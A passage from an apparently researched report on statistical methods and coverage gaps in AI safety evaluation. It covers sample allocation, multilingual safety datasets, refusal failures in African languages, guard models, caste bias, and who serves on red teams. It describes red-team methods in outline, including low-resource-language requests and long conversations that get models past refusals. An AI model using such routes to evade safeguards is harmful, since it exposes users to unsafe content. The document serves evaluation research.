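| At least 150 each | 700, 150, 150 | 0.70 | 4.0 |
| Equal | 334, 333, 333 | 0.98 | 2.7 |

Neyman allocation more than doubles the Swahili sample because Swahili results vary more, but 23 prompts are still too few to say much about them. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) shows that small groups can also get few samples in real data, using apartments for sale in 14 Finnish districts. Of 112 sampled apartments, Neyman allocation took two from each of the two smallest districts and 16 from Helsinki, while equal allocation took eight from every district.

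Neyman allocation also requires the evaluator to know in advance how much each group's results vary. A trial run can estimate this, but relying on that estimate is risky for small groups. If the chatbot's true failure rate in Swahili were 2%, ten trial prompts would produce no failures 82% of the time. The estimated variation would then be zero, and the formula would give Swahili no further prompts. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes a method that keeps revising its estimates during the test.

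Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a version of the formula to reduce the number of answers that need grading. They run a small model on all the questions, group the questions by how much its answers differ in meaning, and then choose which ones to grade for the large model. They add a constant to the formula and grade at least one answer per group so that no group is left out. On average, the method needs 22.9% fewer graded answers for the same precision. However, that precision applies to the overall score, and the groups are made up of easy and hard questions rather than people. If the small model kept giving the same wrong answers in a particular language, questions in that language would look easy and get somewhat fewer checks.

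Setting a minimum number of prompts for every group directly limits the error in estimates for small groups. In the example, guaranteeing each language 150 prompts cuts the standard error for Swahili from 15.5 points to 4.0, while raising the standard error of the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.70. In *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012) instead set a required precision for every group and for the population as a whole, then calculate the smallest total sample that achieves all of them.

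Testing more groups takes more work. Testing fifty languages with 150 prompts each requires 7,500 prompts, and for each language, someone who reads it has to check the answers or the program that grades them.

### Groups within groups

The number of cases needed rises much faster when evaluators look at combinations of traits, as *Gender Shades* did for skin tone and sex. Four racial groups, four age bands and two sexes make 32 combinations. At 150 cases each, that is 4,800 cases, and repeating the test in ten languages makes it 48,000. Random sampling is even less efficient. If three unrelated traits each apply to 10% of people, only one person in a thousand has all three, so finding 150 of them takes about 150,000 random draws.

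*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from US hospital records of people with diabetes. The test sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, 620 of whom were 80 or older. Only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators tend to drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other", so nobody learns whether the system performs poorly for them.

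Evaluators can collect more data, but Barocas and colleagues point out that recruiting people directly can be so expensive that only well-funded developers can do it. It also places a greater burden on people who are already at a disadvantage, because evaluators need to recruit a larger fraction of a small group than of a large one.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling stretches the data that evaluators already have. Treating each group separately gives wild estimates for small groups, and treating everyone as one group hides the differences between them. Partial pooling takes a position in between, which depends on how much data the group has:

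estimate = m + B × (observed rate − m), with B = t²/(t² + v)

Here m is the average rate across groups, t is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates, and v is the variance in a group's observed rate due to chance. When a group has little data, v is large, so B is close to 0 and the estimate stays near m. As the group's data grows, B approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the group's observed rate.

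Suppose true failure rates across many languages average 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and v is 0.09/n, its value at a 10% failure rate. A language with four failures in ten prompts gets an estimate of 26%. One with no failures in ten gets about 5%, which is more believable than 0%. A language with 60 failures in 150 prompts gets 38%, close to its observed 40%.

Herlihy and colleagues extend this idea to combinations of traits. Their model's estimate for elderly Hispanic women draws on data from other elderly patients, other Hispanic patients and other women, as well as on medical information such as earlier hospital visits. The model also has a separate term for each combination, so an estimate can depart from the general pattern if the data are strong enough. In a test on records of almost 74,000 hospital admissions, the errors were much smaller than when each group was estimated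 separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Confidence intervals became up to 20% narrower and remained reliable. This is a useful gain, but a group of six patients still provides much less information than a group of 150.

The method can also test whether a combination of traits has a problem of its own or just the sum of two others. The distinction can matter a great deal, as with the South African portraits in *Gender Shades*, where Microsoft's product failed only on darker-skinned women. A model that only added an effect of skin tone to an effect of sex, counting the four groups equally, would understate the error rate for darker-skinned women, putting it at about 18% instead of 23.8%. It would also wrongly estimate a 6% error rate for both lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men.

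Pooling does worst for groups that are unlike the rest. One sampling plan that Keto and Pahkinen tested relied on a pooled model and included no apartments from the two smallest districts. Its estimates of total prices there were typically off by only 7 to 8%, because the apartments resembled those elsewhere. In Helsinki, where the average price was more than three times the national figure, the plan sampled seven apartments and the error was 23%. The error fell to 14% when Neyman allocation raised the sample to 16. Pooled estimates would be similarly unreliable for a language in which a chatbot fails for unusual reasons, and an evaluator cannot know whether a language is like this without testing it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing data "without erasing rare groups" among the field's open problems.

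Government researchers have begun to promote these methods for testing language models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced software from the UK AI Security Institute for pooled analysis, including analysis of tests with fewer than 20 results per group. In the United States, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed a related approach for the standards agency NIST and tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, one of them multilingual. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026), the statistical models often give more precise results than current techniques but rest on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) found that pooled estimates were less biased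 on question-and-answer tests, and noted that AI evaluators still rarely use them.

Polling researchers often add one more step, called post-stratification, which weights the pooled estimates by each group's known share of the population. This corrects for sampling too many people from one group and too few from another. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the standard version takes the sample as given, so it does not model why some users send feedback and others don't. If the Swahili speakers who answer a survey are mostly those who had no trouble with the chatbot, giving their answers more weight makes the estimate worse.

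## Which languages and social groups safety tests cover

Developers often cite tests in a dozen or more languages as evidence that their models are safe for people who don't speak English. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru found in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) that this evidence is thin for some of those languages. Tests for social prejudice are also uneven. Most non-English ones deal with sexism, and a standard American test leaves out caste, which affects hundreds of millions of Indians.

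### Behind the claims of multilingual coverage

In an audit published in August 2026, Onuoha and colleagues chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with little, some and plenty of safety data. They gathered 21 resources that covered at least one of the three and dealt with harmful content or with attempts to make a model produce it. One only retested prompts from another, which left 20 datasets.

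The auditors assessed each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset can be good in one language and poor in another. That gave them seven Hausa sets, ten Swahili sets and eight French sets. For each set they filled in a form with 31 fields, including who wrote the items, whether a native speaker had checked them and whether anyone could download them. They then checked each paper's claims against its methods section and tables and, where possible, against the files online.

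Some of the Hausa data was not publicly available. The paper on *TukaBench* (2026), a test of harmful requests in English and seven African languages, lists 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were online. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder meant to contain them doesn't exist. A third dataset is available only on request, and its paper doesn't give its size.

Swahili has more datasets than French, but they overlap. The same pool of tweets appears in four datasets under different names and with different labels. One of the four has 101,014 labelled items, all from three earlier collections. A developer who tests a model on two of the four may use many of the same tweets twice.

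The auditors also sorted the data into six kinds of harm and noted whether it was originally written or collected in the language itself. In this table, "adapted" means native speakers translated an English test and adjusted it to their culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | native | native | native |
| Harassment | native | native | native |
| Self-harm | none | adapted only | native |
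| Sexual content | translated only | adapted only | native |
| Extremism | none | native, partial | translated only |
| Misinformation | translated or AI-written only | native | translated only |

Neither African language had any native data on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no self-harm data at all. Onuoha and colleagues consider this the most worrying gap because people often talk about these subjects indirectly. Someone thinking about suicide may use a local euphemism that no English test contains, and a model exposed only to translations of blunt English sentences might miss it.

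The differences in the table depend partly on which problems local researchers had reason to study, not only on how much data each language has overall. For example, Swahili has native data on political misinformation, which French lacks, because researchers in Kenya responded to an election.

Kenya's AI safety institute contributed a careful Swahili test to an international exercise. The test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents, but a reader who hears that a government institute has tested AI safety in Swahili could wrongly assume that it also covered questions about suicide.

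The audit has its own weaknesses. One person assessed each dataset, and nobody repeated the assessments independently, although the audit criticizes other datasets for similar omissions. The researchers found their sources by following citations and searching, and they expect that they missed some. The audit also covers only published datasets, and a company may have better Hausa tests that it keeps private.

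Onuoha and colleagues suggest that missing data helps explain which failures developers have fixed. In an earlier test, a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful Swahili requests. A 2026 retest found that developers had largely fixed this problem for single requests, but models still gave harmful answers about 42 to 71% of the time in longer conversations. The audit found only one set of long conversations in Hausa and Swahili that dealt with these harms, and it was AI-written and machine-translated.

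However, the auditors describe the failure rates in long conversations as comparable to those in English. English has far more safety data of every kind, so a shortage of African-language data can't be the main reason for these failures. The auditors say they have shown a correspondence and not a cause.

### Failure rates by language

Several researchers have measured how much less safe models are in some African and Asian languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages, and English requests with the same intent, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of the English requests, 55% of those in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers.

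Faruna concludes that models refuse less often in languages that appear less in their training data. But with 14 requests per language, the difference between Yoruba and Igala is only about three requests, so the ranking of the four languages could easily be due to chance. The difference between English and Igala is less likely to be.

It may still be exaggerated, because the English requests were worded more directly than the others. Faruna also identified most refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot". A model that politely refused in Yoruba could therefore count as having complied, unless its answer was under 20 words, which the program treated as a refusal. (Faruna's summary measure also contains an error. It is defined as the share of English refusals lost, which for Igala would be 1 − 35/90, or 61%, but the reported 55% is just the difference between the two refusal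 rates.)

Gaikwad used more requests, in Yoruba and four languages that Faruna did not test. The model gave 35 unsafe answers, all to translated requests. The second group of requests came with a background text.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 plain requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with background text | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 9.3% |
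| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 9.3% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 6.7% |

In the five translated languages combined, the model gave unsafe answers to 19% of the requests with background text and 4% of the plain ones. Translation programs have more chances to make mistakes in longer texts, so translation errors could explain part of this difference. To check this, Gaikwad kept only the requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, and the rate for each language changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

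Looking at one language at a time avoids the problem with Gaikwad's significance test, which counted each translated request five times. Eight requests got an unsafe answer in Swahili and a safe one in English, and none got the reverse. If the language made no difference, each of the eight would have been as likely to fail in English as in Swahili, and the chance of all eight failing in Swahili would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, the chance is 1 in 32. The gap is probably real for this model, provided the AI model that graded the answers was right.

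Gaikwad started with 100 requests but left out the 25 about copyright. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so its failures on these requests reflected its language skills more than its safety. Leaving them out was sensible, but it removed the only category in which the model would have looked worse in English.

The bigger limitation is that Gaikwad tested only one model, which is now old and, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), small. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with newer models in October 2026, using about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages and the same prompts in English. Roughly half the prompts were harmful and half were harmless. An AI judge scored a sample of the answers from 0 to 100 for how well the model handled the risk and, separately, for how well it used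 the language. These are the scores for five of the ten models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
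| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap was about 2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gap among the ten models. Gaikwad's results are therefore a poor guide to the best commercial models, but they are more relevant to developers who choose a small open model for their app because it is free to download and cheap to run.

Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because they couldn't produce a coherent answer in the language. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make such a model look safe. This protection could disappear as the model gets better at the language.

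The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also from OpenAI and may have favored OpenAI's model. The researchers chose it because other models often refused to judge the material. When they tried Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it gave no judgment on 5% of the harmful prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages. An evaluator who used Gemini and dropped the blank results would lose a much larger share of the African data than of the English data.

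### Guard models

Developers often add a guard model, a second model that checks a conversation and flags content that breaks the rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models work in ten African languages.

The test started with questions that 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda had written for a Google project. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in the country the question came from. Two other AI models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages.

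The guard models had to identify which conversations broke the rules. The researchers scored them from 0 to 100 with F1, which is high only if a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms. They also tested general-purpose models such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek 3.1 on the same task.

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversations, English rules | Everything in an African language |
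| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The middle column is probably the closest to ordinary use, because a company can write its rules in English even if its customers write in Zulu. The best models still lost 11 to 15 points there. Most lost even more when the rules were also in an African language, but some of that loss may come from bad translations of the rules.

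Larger models did not always do better. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 26 points lower than the 20-billion-parameter version when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training in English narrowed the larger model, but they didn't test this.

The models also did worse in some African languages than in others. When everything was translated, they misjudged 24% of the conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. The Nyanja figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 39 conversations.

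The way the researchers removed bad translations left few test items in some languages. They used another AI model to score each translation from 0 to 100 and asked four native speakers to check 20 examples each, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. They then discarded every item in which the translation of either the rules or the conversation scored 70 or less. All 435 Swahili items remained, but Hausa fell from 468 to 278, Igbo from 388 to 98 and Nyanja from 144 to 39. Tumbuka, which like Nyanja is spoken in Malawi, had no items left.

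Onuoha and colleagues criticize the benchmark because its Hausa rules scored 66 on average, below the benchmark's own threshold, while its Swahili rules scored 93. Discarding items partly addresses that criticism, but the filter applied only to the test data, so the 1,656 Hausa items offered for training may still contain many bad translations. Unfortunately, the filter also leaves the smallest tests for the languages that translation software handles worst.

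### What a translated test misses

An evaluator can cheaply translate an English test and put the same questions to a model in many languages, but the translated test covers only the harms its original authors thought of. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes one in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An American test author is unlikely to know that these products exist. One Swahili scenario in *AfriGuard* involves criminals who pose as aid workers to collect money for refugees in Goma, in eastern Congo.

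Translation can also change what a sentence means. Slang, religious references and euphemisms may be translated literally or lost, so a request that was clearly dangerous in English may become harmless. The test then counts a harmless answer as a safe response to a dangerous request. Gaikwad therefore regards the failure rates for translated requests as a lower bound. That is plausible, but a garbled request could also raise the failure rate by confusing a model that would have refused a clear one.

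Even a perfect translation into standard Swahili would leave out some of the ways people write. Many Africans mix languages within a sentence, but only four of the sets in the audit by Onuoha and colleagues included such mixing, three in Swahili and one in Hausa. None of the sets included Ajami, an Arabic-based script that some people use to write Hausa.

Writing a test from scratch in each language solves these problems but makes the results harder to compare. Faruna wrote the West African requests directly in their own languages, so their wording differed from the English requests in ways that may have affected how often the model refused. A translated test at least keeps the intended request the same. Evaluators need some matched translations to measure how much safety a model loses outside English, but they need people who write in Hausa to learn what harms Hausa speakers face.

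Most of the new African tests compromise by using prompts about African situations that were first written in English. *TukaBench* uses prompts that people wrote in English and that were then translated and adapted to each culture. For *AfriGuard*, xAI's model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, and native speakers from the countries concerned judged whether the scenarios were realistic and corrected the machine translations. For nine of the ten language groups, they rated at least 98% of the scenarios plausible and at least 98% culturally authentic, but for Wolof, the main language of Senegal, the figures were 85% and 86%. *AfriGuard* includes sexual content among its ten categories but has no separate category for self-harm. Because its prompts were first written in English, it doesn't fill the gaps that Onuoha and colleagues found.

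Experts wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages for *UbuntuGuard*, but Abdullahi and colleagues built the benchmark from English ones. This made it easier to process every question the same way, but it left out the questions already written in other languages, which needed no translation.

Starting with English prompts can also distort the results. *TukaBench* used GPT-5.2 to remove prompts that the model easily refused, then translated the rest. This filtering makes the test harder, but it may also have removed prompts that a model refuses in English and answers in Igbo, which would best reveal a gap between the two languages.

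Translation can still be useful to developers. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, translating possibly offensive text into English before checking it worked better for most languages with little data than using a classifier that read the original. But in another, training a content filter for Singapore on simple translations made it worse, and the researchers got better results with local examples that included Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. Translation seems to work better for detecting insults and threats that exist everywhere than for deciding what counts as harmful in a particular place.

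### Which prejudices researchers test for

A test for social prejudice can be in the right language and still cover the wrong groups. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 studies of bias in languages other than English, published up to the end of 2024. Ninety-two of them, or 87%, examined sexism. A study can examine several kinds of prejudice, but no other kind was examined nearly as often.

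Of the studies on gender, 72 represented only men and women, while 18 included non-binary people and eight included transgender people.

The 106 studies used tests in 67 languages. Gamboa and colleagues counted a multilingual test once for each of its languages. They found 30 tests in Chinese, 28 in Spanish, 24 each in French and German, seven in Swedish and two in Swahili. They found none in Hausa or Javanese, which are both among the world's 35 most widely spoken languages.

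In the review, 64% of the tests were in Indo-European languages. This is a weaker sign of neglect, since the family includes Hindi and Bengali as well as French, and accounts for a large share of the world's speakers. The review covered mainly the literature on language processing in English-language databases, so it could have missed tests that local researchers published elsewhere.

In English, researchers have concentrated on gender and race. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys covering more than 380 papers on these two subjects. Race as a category doesn't always carry over to other countries. Swedish and South Korean researchers merged it with ethnicity and nationality, and a Korean team added pregnancy, marital status and family structure. A Chinese test added household registration, the official status that ties people to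 their home region.

A translated question can test for the opposite of a local prejudice. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used American test, asks a model ambiguous questions about people from different groups and checks whether it falls back on stereotypes. One item tests the stereotype that links drug use with poverty. Korean researchers who adapted the test found that Koreans associate drug use with the rich. If that item were translated directly, a model that had absorbed the Korean prejudice would look unbiased.

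Of the 106 studies that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, 74 included no attempt to reduce the bias they examined. One reason may be that many methods for reducing bias in English need special datasets that don't exist in other languages.

### Caste in India

Caste is a hereditary ranking that originated in Hinduism and also affects many Indians of other religions. Brahmins are at the top and Dalits, long treated as untouchable, are at the bottom. Caste traditionally determined people's occupations. Seth and colleagues estimate that about 64% of Indians, or 900 million people, belong to castes and tribes that the government officially recognizes as disadvantaged.

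BBQ has categories for age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class, and sexual orientation, but none for caste. Gamboa and colleagues report that English bias datasets generally omit caste. A developer who relied on these tests could get an excellent score without asking its model about Dalits. Researchers knew about the omission. Several teams had published work on caste in language technology by 2022, and another added caste to an adapted version of an English test in 2024.

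Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 short stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states to see whom it would include without being told whom to write about. These occasions usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention caste where relevant. Some prompts asked for a single story, while others showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers read every story, recorded the religions and castes in it, and compared the results with official population figures.

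GPT-4 Turbo wrote about dominant groups far more often than their share of the population would justify. Asking for a different story sometimes narrowed the gaps, but large ones remained.

A model can leave people out without any hostility towards them. If 80% of the weddings in its training texts are Hindu and it always writes the most typical wedding, all of its weddings will be Hindu. Seth and colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect and conclude that more varied training data may not be enough to fix it. They could not inspect OpenAI's training data, so they had to guess how much of the imbalance was already there. Writing too many Brahmin weddings is also a different problem from insulting Dalits, and a company could fix either without fixing the other.

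An MIT Technology Review investigation published in October 2025 found that caste bias was "rampant" in OpenAI's newer products, including GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to The Living Library. Singha, a Dalit academic in the article who was the first in his family to graduate from college, said that ChatGPT "reaffirms who is normal or fit to write an academic cover letter".

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that, in sentence-completion tests, GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who was clever. Over thousands of prompts, the model tended to give upper-caste surnames such as Sharma and Iyer to engineers and professors. It associated Dalit names with dirt and danger, or with inspiring stories of people who had overcome their circumstances.

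The second completion is stronger evidence than the first because it has no similar basis in fact. Many of India's sewage cleaners are Dalits, so the first completion partly reflects Indian society, although repeating it can still reinforce the stereotype. Filling in a blank also forces a model to choose an answer, which an ordinary user's question may not do.

*Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, a LessWrong post, reports that three of the first ten images Sora produced for the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Ten images are too few to tell how often this happens, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65%. But the error is so degrading that a developer has reason to act without knowing the exact rate.

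The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 do not show whether OpenAI's models became more or less biased over time, because one study counted the people in stories and the other tests used fill-in-the-blank prompts. Finding out would require giving both models the same caste test.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that India was the company's second-largest market, so the lack of attention to caste can't be due to a small number of users. If the company had ranked problems by how many users they affected, caste prejudice against most of India's population would have ranked high, but only if somebody had measured it.

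OpenAI has since made a larger effort to test its models on Indian subjects, with the benchmark described in *Introducing IndQA*. Experts in India wrote difficult questions in ten fields, together with criteria for grading the answers. They wrote in their own languages, which avoids many of the problems of translation. However, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time got wrong, so a model's score doesn't show how often it fails on the questions Indians normally ask. This selection also makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair, since the questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's.

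IndQA was also designed to measure how well a model reasons about Indian subjects, not whether it treats Indians equally. A model could explain the history of caste perfectly and still show caste bias, for example by giving the professor's job to someone named Sharma, a common Brahmin surname.

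## Who attacks the model and who judges the result

A developer finds a prejudice like caste bias only if an attacker thinks to test for it and a rater recognizes it in the answer. An attacker who has never heard of caste won't ask a model to describe a sewage cleaner and a professor, and a rater who doesn't know that Sharma is a Brahmin surname will see nothing wrong with the result. The evidence that people's backgrounds affect how they rate answers is clearer than the evidence that they affect how people attack, but the main experiment gave attackers little chance to use what they knew.

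### Who is on a red team

Developers publish little about the people who test their models. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) notes that very few red-team reports give the demographics of those who judged the attacks. In early studies that described their red teamers, including one by Anthropic in 2022, most were white, heterosexual, cisgender and non-disabled, and men often outnumbered women. Teams that made no effort to recruit a varied group were probably even more uniform. These studies are too old to describe today's teams, but recent interviews suggest that many testers still have similar training and only a vague idea of whom they are protecting.

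Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had built or reused public collections of attack prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. They lived in eight countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Twenty described red teaming as a search through the vast space of possible prompts, and judged it by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space they covered. Good coverage here means that the prompts differ from one another, which does not guarantee that they include the harms that Hausa speakers or Dalits face. Nineteen tested only single messages, although a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply later in the conversation.

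Only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited agreed to take part, so the study mainly describes academics. But the researchers gave priority to people whose datasets were widely downloaded and cited, so those people's choices can affect far more than their own experiments.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, only two of whom were women. One man at a large social media platform was on a team of four who divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing outside it. When the researchers asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of one company's shopping site. Few of the red teamers drew on research about users. One company put users on its red team, but it chose particularly aggressive ones because they were good at causing disruption.

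The interviews show how a list written by someone else can determine, before a red team starts work, what it will find. They can't establish how common such practices are, because the researchers found many of the interviewees through acquaintances.

### An experiment with matched attackers and raters

In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether it helps to have members of a group do the attacking and the rating. In their experiment, called STAR, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's language model, averaging about 16 turns each, and 286 people judged the results. Many people did both, but never for the same conversation.

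A program wrote each attacker's instructions by filling in up to five blanks. These were the rule the model should break, how hard to push it, what kind of use to imitate, the topic (which attackers could choose) and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. For example, an attacker might have to coax the model into a stereotype about Black women while pretending to look for information. Members of the targeted group were to carry out half of the attacks that targeted a group.

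Two raters then judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons in writing. For hate speech and stereotypes, these were normally in-group raters, people who belonged to the targeted group. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and added a rating. The researchers also gave some conversations to out-group raters for comparison. In this table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if group membership had no effect.

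| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters: hate speech flagged | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters: stereotypes flagged | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Raters: both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attackers: broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers: broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The text and the October 2024 revision of *STAR* both give the out-group raters' combined figure as 30%, which must be a mistake. Even the table's 39% looks slightly low, because two rates of 41% can't average 39%. The real gap between in-group and out-group raters is probably between four and six points, and only the difference on hate speech is statistically clear.

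In-group raters flagged indirect references to the group and "positive" stereotypes more often than out-group raters did. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge something offensive a user wrote, and more likely to accept a refusal or a disclaimer as proof that the answer was safe.

These results don't establish who was right, since nobody had an independent measure of harm. Someone who distrusts in-group raters could call the extra flags oversensitivity. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult targets know more about it and have a stronger claim to judge it. Their experiment supports the point about knowledge, since in-group raters picked up on indirect references, but flag rates can't settle the moral question of who has the stronger claim to judge.

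Matching attackers to the targeted group made no significant difference to their success. However, the instructions told every attacker which group to target and which rule to break, so the experiment did not test whether members of the targeted group would choose different targets. The result is therefore weaker evidence against recruiting varied attackers than it looks.

The structured instructions also spread the attacks evenly enough across groups for the researchers to compare combinations of race and gender. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. But it produced stereotypes about women of color more often than about white men, which the researchers would have missed if they had tested race and gender separately.

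The work took 3,236 hours, or about 23 minutes per conversation, but the measured population was limited. All participants lived in the United States and wrote their attacks in English. Only 1% were 65 or older, and the researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted.

### What red teams look for and what users flag

Weidinger and colleagues compared red teaming with ordinary use. They took conversations from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 red team and a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, and added conversations that real users had flagged because the model behaved badly. A program sorted nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 clusters by the similarity of their text, and reviewers named the clusters. The table shows the share of each collection in seven of these clusters.

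| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
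| Racism | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |

Advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 conversations that users flagged, but only 20 of the 3,767 from Anthropic's red team. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 13 of the user-flagged conversations and 797 of the red team's.

The red teams may have been looking in the right places. Users may flag an answer because it is useless, and a bad restaurant tip matters less than instructions for a weapon. Red teams are supposed to look for rare and serious failures, and someone who gets the help they wanted with a crime has no reason to report it. The collections also came from different models, and users could upload files while the STAR attackers could not. But a user who trusts a model's advice can be seriously harmed without anyone attacking the model, and a red team that imitates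 only criminals will not find out how this happens.

STAR's conversations dealt mostly with gender, race and medicine because its instructions asked for those subjects. Anthropic's and DEF CON's red teamers had much more freedom, but Anthropic's still concentrated on malicious requests and DEF CON's on passwords and personal data. Attackers who choose their own subjects apparently do not cover everything, because they tend to try what they already know or what seems likely to work.

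### How much a rater's background explains

After STAR, researchers at Google asked a larger panel to judge images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The researchers divided the raters into 30 groups by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 images and rated on a five-point scale how harmful each one was to them and how harmful others would find it.

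Black raters tended to see more harm than White raters, and women more than men. In a random pair of one Black and one White rater, the Black rater gives the higher score for personal harm about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for women compared with men is 55%. For the youngest and oldest raters it is 50.3%, a difference too small to matter in practice.

Combining race and age revealed differences that neither trait showed alone. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.04 for Generation Z, but 1.39 for Black raters of Generation Z. For Black raters aged 44 or older, it was only 1.06. A panel with the right number of Black people and the right number of young people could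 therefore still miss the views of young Black people.

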